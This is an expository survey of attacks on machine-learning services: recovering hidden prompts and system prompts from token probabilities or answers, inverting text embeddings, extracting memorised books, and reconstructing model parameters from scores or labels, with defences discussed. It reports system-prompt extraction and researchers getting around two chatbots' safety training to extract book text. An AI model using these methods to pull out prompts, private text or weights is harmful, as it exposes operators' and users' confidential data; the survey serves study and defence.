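An attacker can sometimes recover a private text from a language model word for word, because the text is a string of tokens from a fixed list, whereas inverting a face recogniser gives at best a good likeness. The text may be part of the training data or a prompt, which the model receives while it runs. Companies that build chat services usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every user's message, and some want to keep it secret. Prompts can also contain a patient's history or passages from internal documents.

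*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two attackers who might try to recover a prompt. The first is a customer of a chat service, who can ask many questions and collect many answers that all depend on the same system prompt. The second controls the last of several computers that share the work of running a model, and sees only one output for another user's prompt.

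### Prompts from next-token probabilities

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reconstructed hidden prompts using only the probabilities a language model computes for the first token of its answer.

To test whether a model's next-word probabilities contain information about earlier words, researchers replaced one word with a synonym near the start of 100 Wikipedia passages. They then compared the model's predictions at later points in the original and altered versions. The effect of the swap faded with distance on a measure that gives most weight to likely tokens. But a bit-by-bit comparison of the two lists of probabilities still showed differences, largely among tokens that the model would almost never choose.

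A list of probabilities can also hold far more information than a prompt. Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model and the target of the attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token prompt therefore contains at most about 300 bits, while 32,000 probabilities at 16 bits each can hold 512,000 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, the inverter, to recover the prompt from the list of probabilities. They collected 2.33 million prompts from public datasets, ran them through Llama 2 and recorded the probabilities for the next token. They then trained T5, a small language model that reads one text and writes another, to produce each prompt from its probabilities. T5 expects a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word, so they took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces and used a small network to turn each piece into a vector. Once the inverter is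 trained, an attacker needs only one list of probabilities to try to recover a new prompt.

The inverter exactly recovered 27 per cent of the prompts held back from training from the base version of Llama 2, and 23 per cent from the chat version. The reconstructions scored 78 and 76 out of 100 on token F1, which combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that are in the reconstruction. Even the inexact reconstructions therefore had most of the right words. On two sets of prompts unlike the training data, exact recovery from the chat version fell to 8 and 7 per cent.

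The attack recovers a prompt's topic much better than the names in it, which accounted for many of the errors. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced the same question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a separate test with personal details, it got the country right in 76 to 87 per cent of cases and the last name in only 1 or 2 per cent.

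### When the API returns fewer probabilities

Many APIs that offer logprobs return them only for the few most likely tokens. Morris and colleagues tested how much this restriction helps, using a smaller training set and prompts of at most 16 tokens, so the scores below are comparable only with each other.

| Probabilities the inverter sees | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 21.5 |
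| 1,000 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens accounted for 98 per cent of the probability on average, yet the inverter did much worse with only their probabilities than with the full list. With ten probabilities it did no better than with one. An operator who returns only the top ten therefore removes nearly all the information this attack uses, while a customer who wants to know which words the model considered loses little.

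The protection fails if an attacker can rebuild the missing probabilities. Attackers can often do this when an API also lets callers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Morris and colleagues simulated such an API and recovered useful probabilities from it. They also trained an inverter to recover prompts from the text of a single answer. It recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 was 65. They concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and have the model always choose its most likely token.

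### Prompts from ordinary answers

Six months later, *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that text alone was enough to recover many prompts. Its inverter used 64 different answers to the same hidden prompt instead of one, because each answer reveals slightly different things about the prompt. If one answer about coal mentions "nonrenewable resources" and another begins "Of the options given", the prompt was probably a multiple-choice question about energy. After training on only 30,000 prompts, the inverter recovered 21 per cent of the prompts to Llama 2's chat version exactly.

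Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, went back to probabilities, but took them from many positions in the answer. Full lists for many positions are expensive to collect and too long for an inverter to read. They found that most of each list is redundant. By the definition of softmax,

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

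because the subtraction cancels the sum that all the probabilities share. The model computes every logit z from the same much shorter list of numbers, its final hidden state, by multiplying and adding. A few thousand logprobs therefore contain as much information as all of them. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 would do the work of 100,277.

With 64 positions, the inverter recovered 51 per cent of the prompts exactly. Later positions help because a model often returns to a detail of the prompt only after several words. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" once the model wrote "fear". The base version of Llama 2 tends to repeat its prompt verbatim, while the chat version paraphrases it.

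All these results are for the chat version of Llama 2, on held-out prompts from the same collection:

| What the attacker sees for each prompt | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of one answer | 0% | 65.1 |
| Text of 64 answers | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Probabilities at one position | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Probabilities at 64 positions | 51.1% | 88.9 |

Withholding probabilities cut exact recovery by more than half in this comparison, but an attacker who collected enough answers could still recover a fifth of the prompts exactly. The advantage of probabilities also disappeared when the attacker used an inverter on a model it wasn't trained for. On Mistral 7B, an inverter built for Llama 2 reached a token F1 of 38 with probabilities and 61 with text. An attacker who has the probabilities usually has the text too, so they can use whichever works better.

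System prompts are harder to recover, partly because they are longer and partly because developers train chat models not to reveal them. Zhang and colleagues used four harmless requests, such as asking a chatbot for 16 short sentences about itself, and collected 64 answers in total. On real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a shop for customised chatbots, the reconstructions had a token F1 of only 38. They were far from word-for-word copies, but someone cloning a chatbot needs only a prompt that works similarly. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate whether each reconstruction would probably produce similar outputs to the original, and 66 per cent passed. These ratings were noisy, and prompts that were nearly the same sometimes failed.

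An operator can't easily filter out such requests, because ordinary customers ask the same things. Always choosing the most likely token probably wouldn't stop the attack either, since the attacker gets varied answers by varying the questions. But the attack misses anything the answers don't reflect. For example, if a system prompt tells the chatbot to change roles when a user types a secret keyword, an attacker who never types it sees no sign of the second role. Zhang and colleagues advise operators not to treat prompts as secrets.

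These experiments used short prompts and models that are now old. Under the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 45 per cent of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat but 33 per cent from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, so rates for current models may well be lower.

### Turning embeddings back into text

The vector that an embedding service returns for a text is a privacy risk when someone other than the sender gets it. The sender already has the text, so the vector reveals nothing private to them. But companies often store embeddings of their documents in a database run by another firm, so that a program can find the passages relevant to a question. Some send the host only the vectors, assuming that nobody can recover the text from them.

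Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong for short texts. Their attack, Vec2Text, assumes that the attacker has a stolen vector and can query the embedding model that produced it:

1. A first model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, guesses a text from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker submits the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
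3. A second model takes the guess, the two vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for as long as the new vector gets closer to the stolen one.

The attacker measures how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In one example, the text was a one-line biography of the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the wrong birth date and birthplace, with a cosine of 0.85, and the fourth matched the text exactly, including punctuation.

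For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, with several candidate corrections at each round, the attack recovered 92 per cent exactly. The re-embedding in step 2 greatly improves recovery. With one candidate per round, the attack recovered 52 per cent of the texts when the corrector received the vector of its latest guess, and 4 per cent when it didn't.

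The rate of exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer. With an OpenAI embedding model, it was 61 per cent for texts of about 32 tokens and 8 per cent for texts of about 81, although the longer reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84. The vector has more than enough capacity to encode 81 tokens, so a better search might recover more, and Morris and colleagues found that more searching always helped.

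Vec2Text is also much better with names than the prompt inverter. It recovered 89 per cent of full names from hospital notes that had been cut to 32 tokens and given fake names. The datasets differ, but Vec2Text probably does better because it can test a guess. If it writes "Arpson" for "Arntson", the guess's vector doesn't quite match the original's, and it can try again. Five rounds of a similar correction loop on next-token probabilities made the prompt inverter's results slightly worse.

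In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. On texts of 60 to 80 characters, and ignoring capitalisation, they exactly recovered 47 per cent of health-related instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 32 per cent from Mistral's mistral-embed. For general instructions, the figures were 25 and 19 per cent. The health questions may have been easier to recover because many begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of", so these rates don't necessarily apply to medical records. The attack needed fairly little computation, since training both inversion models for the OpenAI vectors took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

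### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model, but keeping that model private may not protect a company's vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to translate vectors from an unknown model into the vector space of a model that the attacker can query. The attacker does not need vectors from both models for any text.

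This can work because different models place texts in similar patterns. Two complaints about late parcels are close together in either model's space, and both are far from a recipe, even if the two models' numbers have nothing in common. The translator learns to line up these patterns. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is adjusted until the second network no longer can. That alone could match a complaint with a recipe, so the training also requires that a vector translated to the other space and back returns to where it started, and that distances between pairs of texts stay about the same.

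Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors per model, from different texts. On new texts of the same kind, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. On patient records, which were unlike the training texts, the rate ranged from as low as 1 per cent for some pairs to 100 per cent for one pair whose spaces were already similar. The translations preserved enough meaning to classify documents and infer attributes such as the topic of an email, but this reveals less than Vec2Text, which recovers text word for word. The attack also needs a large collection of vectors, so it threatens a stolen database more than a single leaked embedding.

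### What to do with vectors

Morris and colleagues tried adding random noise to each embedding. A small amount reduced the reconstruction score from 80 to 10 out of 100 and made search results only 2 per cent worse. Ten times as much noise made search useless. These figures are encouraging, but the inversion models were trained only on noise-free embeddings, and an attacker who expects noise could train on noisy ones. Several defences for face recognisers seemed just as effective until researchers adapted the attack.

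Until someone tests such attacks, it is safer to guard vectors as strictly as the texts they came from. A search API can return the name of the matching document, or the passage if the caller is allowed to read it, and leave out the stored vector.

Precise similarity scores can give the vector away too. If all vectors have length 1, the score for a stored document e and a query q is

s = e_1 q_1 + e_2 q_2 + … + e_d q_d

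A caller who can embed their own queries knows every q, so each score is one linear equation in the d unknown numbers of e. If the embedding has 768 numbers, the caller can solve for all of them using one document's exact scores on 768 sufficiently different queries, then run Vec2Text on the result. Returning only a ranking or heavily rounded scores makes this much harder.

A model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for every token, can reveal even more than an embedding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that language models are injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same output. The activations would then determine the prompt exactly. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because some of their steps merge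 different inputs. For example, a normalisation layer merges the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) by scaling them to the same length. The paper accepts that language models are invertible for a restricted set of inputs.

The two claims are compatible if the restricted set is ordinary text, because a model can merge many vectors without merging any two that real tokens produce. To recover the text, an attacker still needs a practical way to search, and activations precise enough that rounding doesn't make two texts look alike. The search is practical for someone who has the weights and the activations at every position. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the attacker can try every token there, keep the match and move on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2 million trials,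 compared with 10^100 for trying every possible prompt. Ordinary chat APIs don't return activations, but computers that share the work of running a model send them to one another.

### Books that models have memorised

A language model can also reproduce passages from its training data. Anyone with the weights can measure how likely this is without waiting for it to happen. They give the model the opening of a passage and multiply the probabilities of the tokens that follow in the original:

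P(passage | opening) = p(x_1 | opening) × p(x_2 | opening, x_1) × … × p(x_n | opening, x_1, …, x_(n−1))

If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of about 60 per cent. At 0.9 per token it is about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.2, which would still be a high probability for ordinary prose, it is about 1 in 10^35. A passage with a probability of even 0.5 per cent is therefore almost certainly memorised or follows a very predictable pattern.

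*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Given the book's first few words, it could reproduce nearly all the rest. The paper addresses copyright lawsuits, in which both sides make sweeping claims about memorisation, and its results don't fit either side's account.

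To find out whether a model has memorised a passage, someone who receives only text from it has to get it to produce the passage. If the probability of this is 0.5 per cent per attempt, it takes 200 attempts on average, and a tester who stops after 20 will usually conclude that the model hasn't memorised the passage. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a text is safe from extraction.

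Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), tried to extract books from four commercial models. They gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was similar enough to the original, they kept asking for more to get the rest of the book. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the opening without further persuasion. The researchers had to get around the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before those models would do so. The extraction did not always succeed, and all four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

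The attack uses only the text of the model's answers, so removing logprobs does not stop it. Removing them does make memorisation harder to measure, including for an author who wants to know whether a model has copied their book. To keep memorised passages out of answers, developers have to act during training, for example by removing repeated copies of a document or using differential privacy, or check each answer before sending it. A company that runs its own API can compare answers with a list of protected texts and block long matches, but once it has published the weights, anyone can run the model without that check.

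## Reconstructing a model's parameters from its answers

An attacker can compute some models' weights from their answers, and for the simplest models this takes only school algebra.

### One equation per score

Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability p:

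p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b)))

Anyone who receives p can undo the last step by computing the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the x's, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias. Each score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 sufficiently different queries determine them all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this worked against the commercial services of the time.

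Take a model with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x_1, x_2) | Score | Log-odds | Score to one decimal | Log-odds of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.405 |

With both inputs at zero, only the bias is left, so b = 0.5. The second query adds the first weight to the bias, so w_1 = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Likewise, w_2 = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. With full-precision scores, the attacker recovers the model exactly. If the API rounds its scores to one decimal, the same arithmetic gives a rough copy, with w_1 ≈ 1.79, w_2 ≈ −0.81 and b ≈ 0.41.

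In 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise scores. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Training a model on more data does not make it harder to copy.

The researchers also attacked models that they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. Copying one that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Others were slightly harder to copy because Amazon sorted numeric inputs into bins before passing them to the model, so the attacker first had to find the edges of the bins. The copies still agreed with the originals on every input tested.

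Models with several classes give several equations per query, but the equations are no longer linear. The attacker solves them numerically by adjusting a copy until its scores match those the API returned. This also works for small neural networks, and it doesn't always need as many equations as unknowns. For a face recogniser with 412,160 parameters, 41,216 queries produced a copy good enough to invert, and the attacker could then reconstruct the faces of all 40 people offline. Inverting the original through its API would have taken about 800,000 queries.

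Some models contain training examples among their parameters. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, scores an input by comparing it with stored examples. When Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations for such a model, the solution included recognisable copies of the model's stored handwritten digits.

### Rounding the scores

BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the extraction of multi-class models. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

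In those tests the attacker treated the rounded scores as if they were exact. An attacker who expects rounding can do better by searching for the jumps in the rounded score, as in model inversion. In the example above, the one-decimal score changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true score is 0.65, and the log-odds there are ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.619. Keeping x_2 at zero and halving the interval each time, the attacker finds this jump at x_1 = 0.0595. The next jump, where the log-odds are 1.099, is at x_1 = 0.2993. So

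w_1 = (1.099 − 0.619) / (0.2993 − 0.0595) ≈ 2.00

which is the true weight. Locating a jump to within a millionth of the search range takes about 20 queries, so for this kind of model rounding multiplies the attacker's work by about 20. The trick needs inputs that can take finely spaced values. If every input is a tick box, the attacker can't home in on a jump, and rounding protects the model better.

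### What labels leave

A label has only one jump, at the decision boundary, where the score is 0.5 and the log-odds are zero. In the example, a binary search along the first axis finds the boundary at x_1 = −0.25, and another along the second axis finds it at x_2 = 0.5. That gives two equations:

−0.25 w_1 + b = 0 and 0.5 w_2 + b = 0

So w_1 = 4b and w_2 = −2b. The label at (0, 0) is positive, so b is positive, but no further query can reveal its size. A model with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 gives the same label as the original for every input. The only thing the attacker cannot recover is the model's confidence, which isn't needed to reproduce its decisions.

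Lowd and Meek published this attack in 2005. On Tramèr and colleagues' two-class models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Tramèr and colleagues got a nearly perfect copy with fewer queries by training a surrogate on the labels, querying the inputs for which its predictions were least certain, and training it again. The table lists the average number of queries and the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agreed.

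| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

Withholding scores made extraction 20 to 100 times more expensive. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 108,200 queries cost about $11. That may be too much for someone who only wants to save on fees, but an attacker trying to get past a fraud detector could easily afford it.

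### Decision trees and a field nobody needed

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a parcel is larger than 40 centimetres, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label and a score. The score doesn't vary smoothly with the input, so an attacker has no equations to solve. But it often differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it to recognise which leaf an input has reached. They then change one feature of the input at a time. If a size of 50 leads to one leaf and sizes of 0 and 100 lead to others, the attacker can find the thresholds in between by binary search, then repeat the process from each new leaf.

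BigML's responses made decision trees much easier to extract. The service accepted queries with some inputs left blank, and evaluation stopped at the first question about a blank field. The response listed the input fields involved, which revealed the field that question tested. An attacker could therefore start with an empty query and reconstruct the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax data, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted a credit-scoring tree exactly from the live service, using 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes.

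Most callers probably had no use for that list, so it is a good candidate for trimming. Rounding also works differently on trees, because it makes separate leaves look the same. Rounding the scores to three or four decimals badly damaged the attack on most of the classification trees. It had no effect on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

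### Accurate copies and faithful copies

"Agreement" in these results means that the copy gives the same answer as the original model, whether or not that answer is correct. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which is how often a copy gives the correct answer, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. If the original mistakes a husky for a wolf, an accurate copy labels it a husky and a faithful copy labels it a wolf. A thief who wants a free classifier would rather have accuracy, while an attacker planning evasion wants fidelity because they hope to exploit the original's mistakes. The limit of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

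An attacker can easily train an accurate copy of a model from its answers. In one experiment, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker used the target to score about 130,000 public pictures, then trained a copy on those scores. The copy had the right class among its top five guesses for 84.8 per cent of test pictures, compared with 83.5 per cent for the same network trained on the pictures' ordinary human labels. Limiting the API to the five highest of its 1,000 scores did not reduce the copy's accuracy, which was then 85.0 per cent.

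Attackers who have plenty of unlabelled pictures need even fewer answers. Jagielski and colleagues copied a ten-class classifier with only 250 queries, using a training method that also learns from unlabelled data. The copy was 88 per cent accurate, compared with 95.8 per cent for the original. However, the unlabelled pictures they used were the original's own training pictures, which a real attacker seldom has.

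Fidelity is harder to get by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same answers about pictures of clothing. Even when they fixed every random choice they could control, two runs agreed on only 93.7 per cent of test pictures, because of tiny variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic. With nothing fixed, the runs agreed on 93.4 per cent. On pictures altered to fool the original, agreement was about 67 per cent.

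*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) quotes the 93.4 per cent as the maximum fidelity in that experiment. It isn't a general maximum, since Jagielski and colleagues' trained copy reached 97.6 per cent on a dataset of house numbers, where the original was more accurate. The figures on altered pictures are better evidence that training doesn't reproduce a model exactly, because an evader cares about those inputs.

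### Finding where a unit switches on

To get functional equivalence, the attacker has to compute the weights. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and applies an activation function. The most convenient activation function for an attacker is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU units make the network piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly.

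Suppose one unit computes 2x_1 − x_2 + 0.5 and the network multiplies its result by 3. The unit contributes nothing to the output while it is off, and a slope of 6 in the direction of x_1 and −3 in the direction of x_2 once it is on. All the other units contribute the same slopes on both sides of the switch, so when the attacker subtracts one set of slopes from the other, only 6 and −3 remain. These are in the same ratio as the unit's weights, 2 and −1. At the switching point, 2x_1 − x_2 + 0.5 = 0, so the attacker can also find the bias on the same scale. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

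For a network with one hidden layer, the attack runs as follows:

1. Query inputs along a straight line and search for the points where the slope changes.
2. At each such point, measure the slopes on both sides in every input direction, and compute the unit's weights from the differences.
3. Work out on which side of the point the unit is on.
4. Solve a set of linear equations for the last layer.

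Step 3 is necessary because a unit that switches on to the right and one that switches on to the left can produce the same change in slope. Jagielski and colleagues ran the whole procedure on networks that classify handwritten digits. For a network with 100,000 parameters, about 1.2 million queries produced a copy that disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test pictures.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks. They compare it to breaking a cipher by choosing messages, seeing them encrypted and working out the key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack, which neural networks are not designed to resist. Their attack recovers the first layer, "peels" it off by computing its output, and repeats the process on the next layer.

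Deeper layers complicate the attack in two ways. First, a switching point could belong to a unit in any layer, so the attacker tries the first-layer calculation on every point. Points from the same first-layer unit give matching weights, while the others give seemingly random numbers. Second, about half the units in a layer are off at any given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several switching points of the same unit.

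One attack recovered a 100,480-parameter network in about 3 million queries and under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million on any input. The attack used about 30 queries per parameter, while the theoretical minimum is one if answers and parameters both have 64 bits.

For deeper networks, the bottleneck was finding the side of its switching point on which each unit is active. Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination within a layer, which is 2^256 possibilities for a layer of 256 units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) showed how to test the units one at a time. At a unit's switching point, the attacker changes the input slightly in a direction that affects that unit much more than the others, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes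 the effect through to the output only when the change turns it on. Other units add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and uses statistics to decide.

Their demonstration used an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, and took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. It recovered only the on-off directions. The rest of the method came from the 2020 attack, which its inventors had shown on much smaller networks. The experiment therefore overcame the worst obstacle but didn't carry out a full extraction on a network of that size.

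### Exact extraction from labels

Returning only labels stopped the attacks of 2019 and 2020 completely, as Jagielski and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both say. A label has no slope for the attacks to measure. For about four years, an operator could reasonably think that a label-only API ruled out exact extraction of neural networks.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) ended that with what it calls the first functionally equivalent extraction of ReLU networks from labels. The attack worked on networks of up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. That parameter count is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the parameters in a small image network connect pixels to the first layer. The 100,480-parameter network above had only 128 hidden units.

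This attack works because a ReLU network is a single linear formula as long as the same units stay on. The attacker finds points on the decision boundary and recovers the formula that applies around them, much as with logistic regression. Each formula reveals part of the parameters. In a network with n units, the formulas for n + 1 particular on-off patterns are enough to work out all the parameters.

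*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Shamir and others, gives an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so a somewhat larger network no longer makes the attack impossibly long. The attack uses the places where the decision boundary bends because a unit switches. At each bend, the attacker can find the direction of the boundary on either side, but not how steep the hidden score is. These two directions span a plane that contains the unit's weights, treated as a direction in the input space. Another bend caused by the same unit, elsewhere on the boundary, gives a second plane, and the weights lie where the two planes meet.

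*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the running time is always polynomial. Some units are on for almost every input, so they rarely bend the decision boundary, and finding a bend they cause can take far too many queries. The paper proposes using later layers to recover what these units do instead.

How much this matters in practice isn't settled. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who worked with scores, never found an always-on unit in a trained network, and they note that the next layer can absorb one with very little error. However, some networks are certainly beyond any such attack. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network can give an unusual output only when k of its inputs have exactly the right values. With ten pixels of 256 levels each, finding those values could take about 10^24 queries.

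Researchers have been removing other restrictions in 2026. Sorting the bends by the unit that caused them used to take most of an attack's computing time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting by several orders of magnitude and applies the method to LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with recovering the on-off directions. Earlier attackers had to know the architecture, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops that requirement. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on one of the defences designed specifically against these attacks.

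An operator of a small classifier should therefore assume that an attacker can eventually reconstruct its parameters from labels alone. Returning only labels still slows the attack, and the attacker needs to send chosen inputs that differ very slightly from one another. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, is harder to attack than one that accepts any list of numbers.

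### Why these attacks don't reach large language models

Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't move a thousandth of the way from one to the other. The exact attacks on neural networks depend on such tiny steps.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that leading models used only ReLU and close relatives of it as activation functions, but most large language models now use smooth functions, which have no switching points to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their attack doesn't work on smooth functions. This barrier may be weakening, as *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites a paper on non-linear activations that Asselineau and colleagues presented at CRYPTO in August 2026. Language models wouldn't consist of flat pieces even with ReLU units, because they also multiply computed values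 by one another when they relate the words of a text.

Rounding errors are another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic, but an error of one part in a million in the first layer still grew to one in ten thousand in the second, and made the third impossible to recover until they found a way to refine each layer before going on. Language models have dozens of layers and usually compute with 16 bits or fewer. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding erases a change of a millionth in an output near 1. Most APIs also return only text, which is usually sampled partly at random.

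Size alone would probably stop the attack. At 30 queries per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 210 billion queries, or more than six years at a thousand queries per second. Much of this does not apply to the final layer, which is linear and outputs the logits, so an API that exposes logprobs can reveal it.

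## How token probabilities exposed a language model's last layer

In 2024 two research groups independently showed that customers of an ordinary API could use token probabilities to work out much of a language model's last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with OpenAI's permission to models the company was selling. They describe it as the first attack to extract precise parameters from a commercial language model.

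### Many logits from few numbers

A language model computes all its logits from its final hidden state, the much shorter list of numbers mentioned earlier. This list, also called the hidden vector g, has h numbers, and h is the model's width. The last layer, W, is a table with one row per token and h columns, and the logits are

z = W g

To get one token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in g and adds the results. The width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently.

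Take a model with four tokens and a width of two, and give it three prompts that produce different hidden vectors:

| Token | Row of W | Logit when g = (1, 2) | Logit when g = (3, 1) | Logit when g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| owl | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can try to build the third response from the other two. The cat and dog logits give two equations, a + 3b = 5 and 2a + b = 5, so a = 2 and b = 1. Doubling the first response and adding the second gives 10 for fox and 5 for owl, which match the third response. This would almost never work if the model had a width of three or four, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two. Each response has four numbers, but all the responses lie in one plane. In a real model, they lie in an h-dimensional subspace of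 a 100,000-dimensional space.

### Reading off the width and the layer

With real models, rounding errors prevent any response from being an exact combination of others. The attacker collects more than h responses, puts them in a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions in which the responses vary, each with a singular value that measures how much they vary along it. The first h values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest drop.

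Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048, however many more responses they collected. The attack found the width of five of the six open models tested to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model hardly uses its last eleven dimensions.

The same calculation gives W, though not uniquely. In the toy case, the attacker can use the first two responses as the columns of a substitute for W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). The numbers differ from the real ones, but the relations between tokens are the same. For example, the fox row is still the sum of the cat and dog rows. In general, the attacker gets W G, where G is an unknown invertible matrix of h by h numbers. The attack can't determine G, because a model with the last layer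 W G and hidden vectors G⁻¹g would return the same logits:

(W G)(G⁻¹ g) = W g

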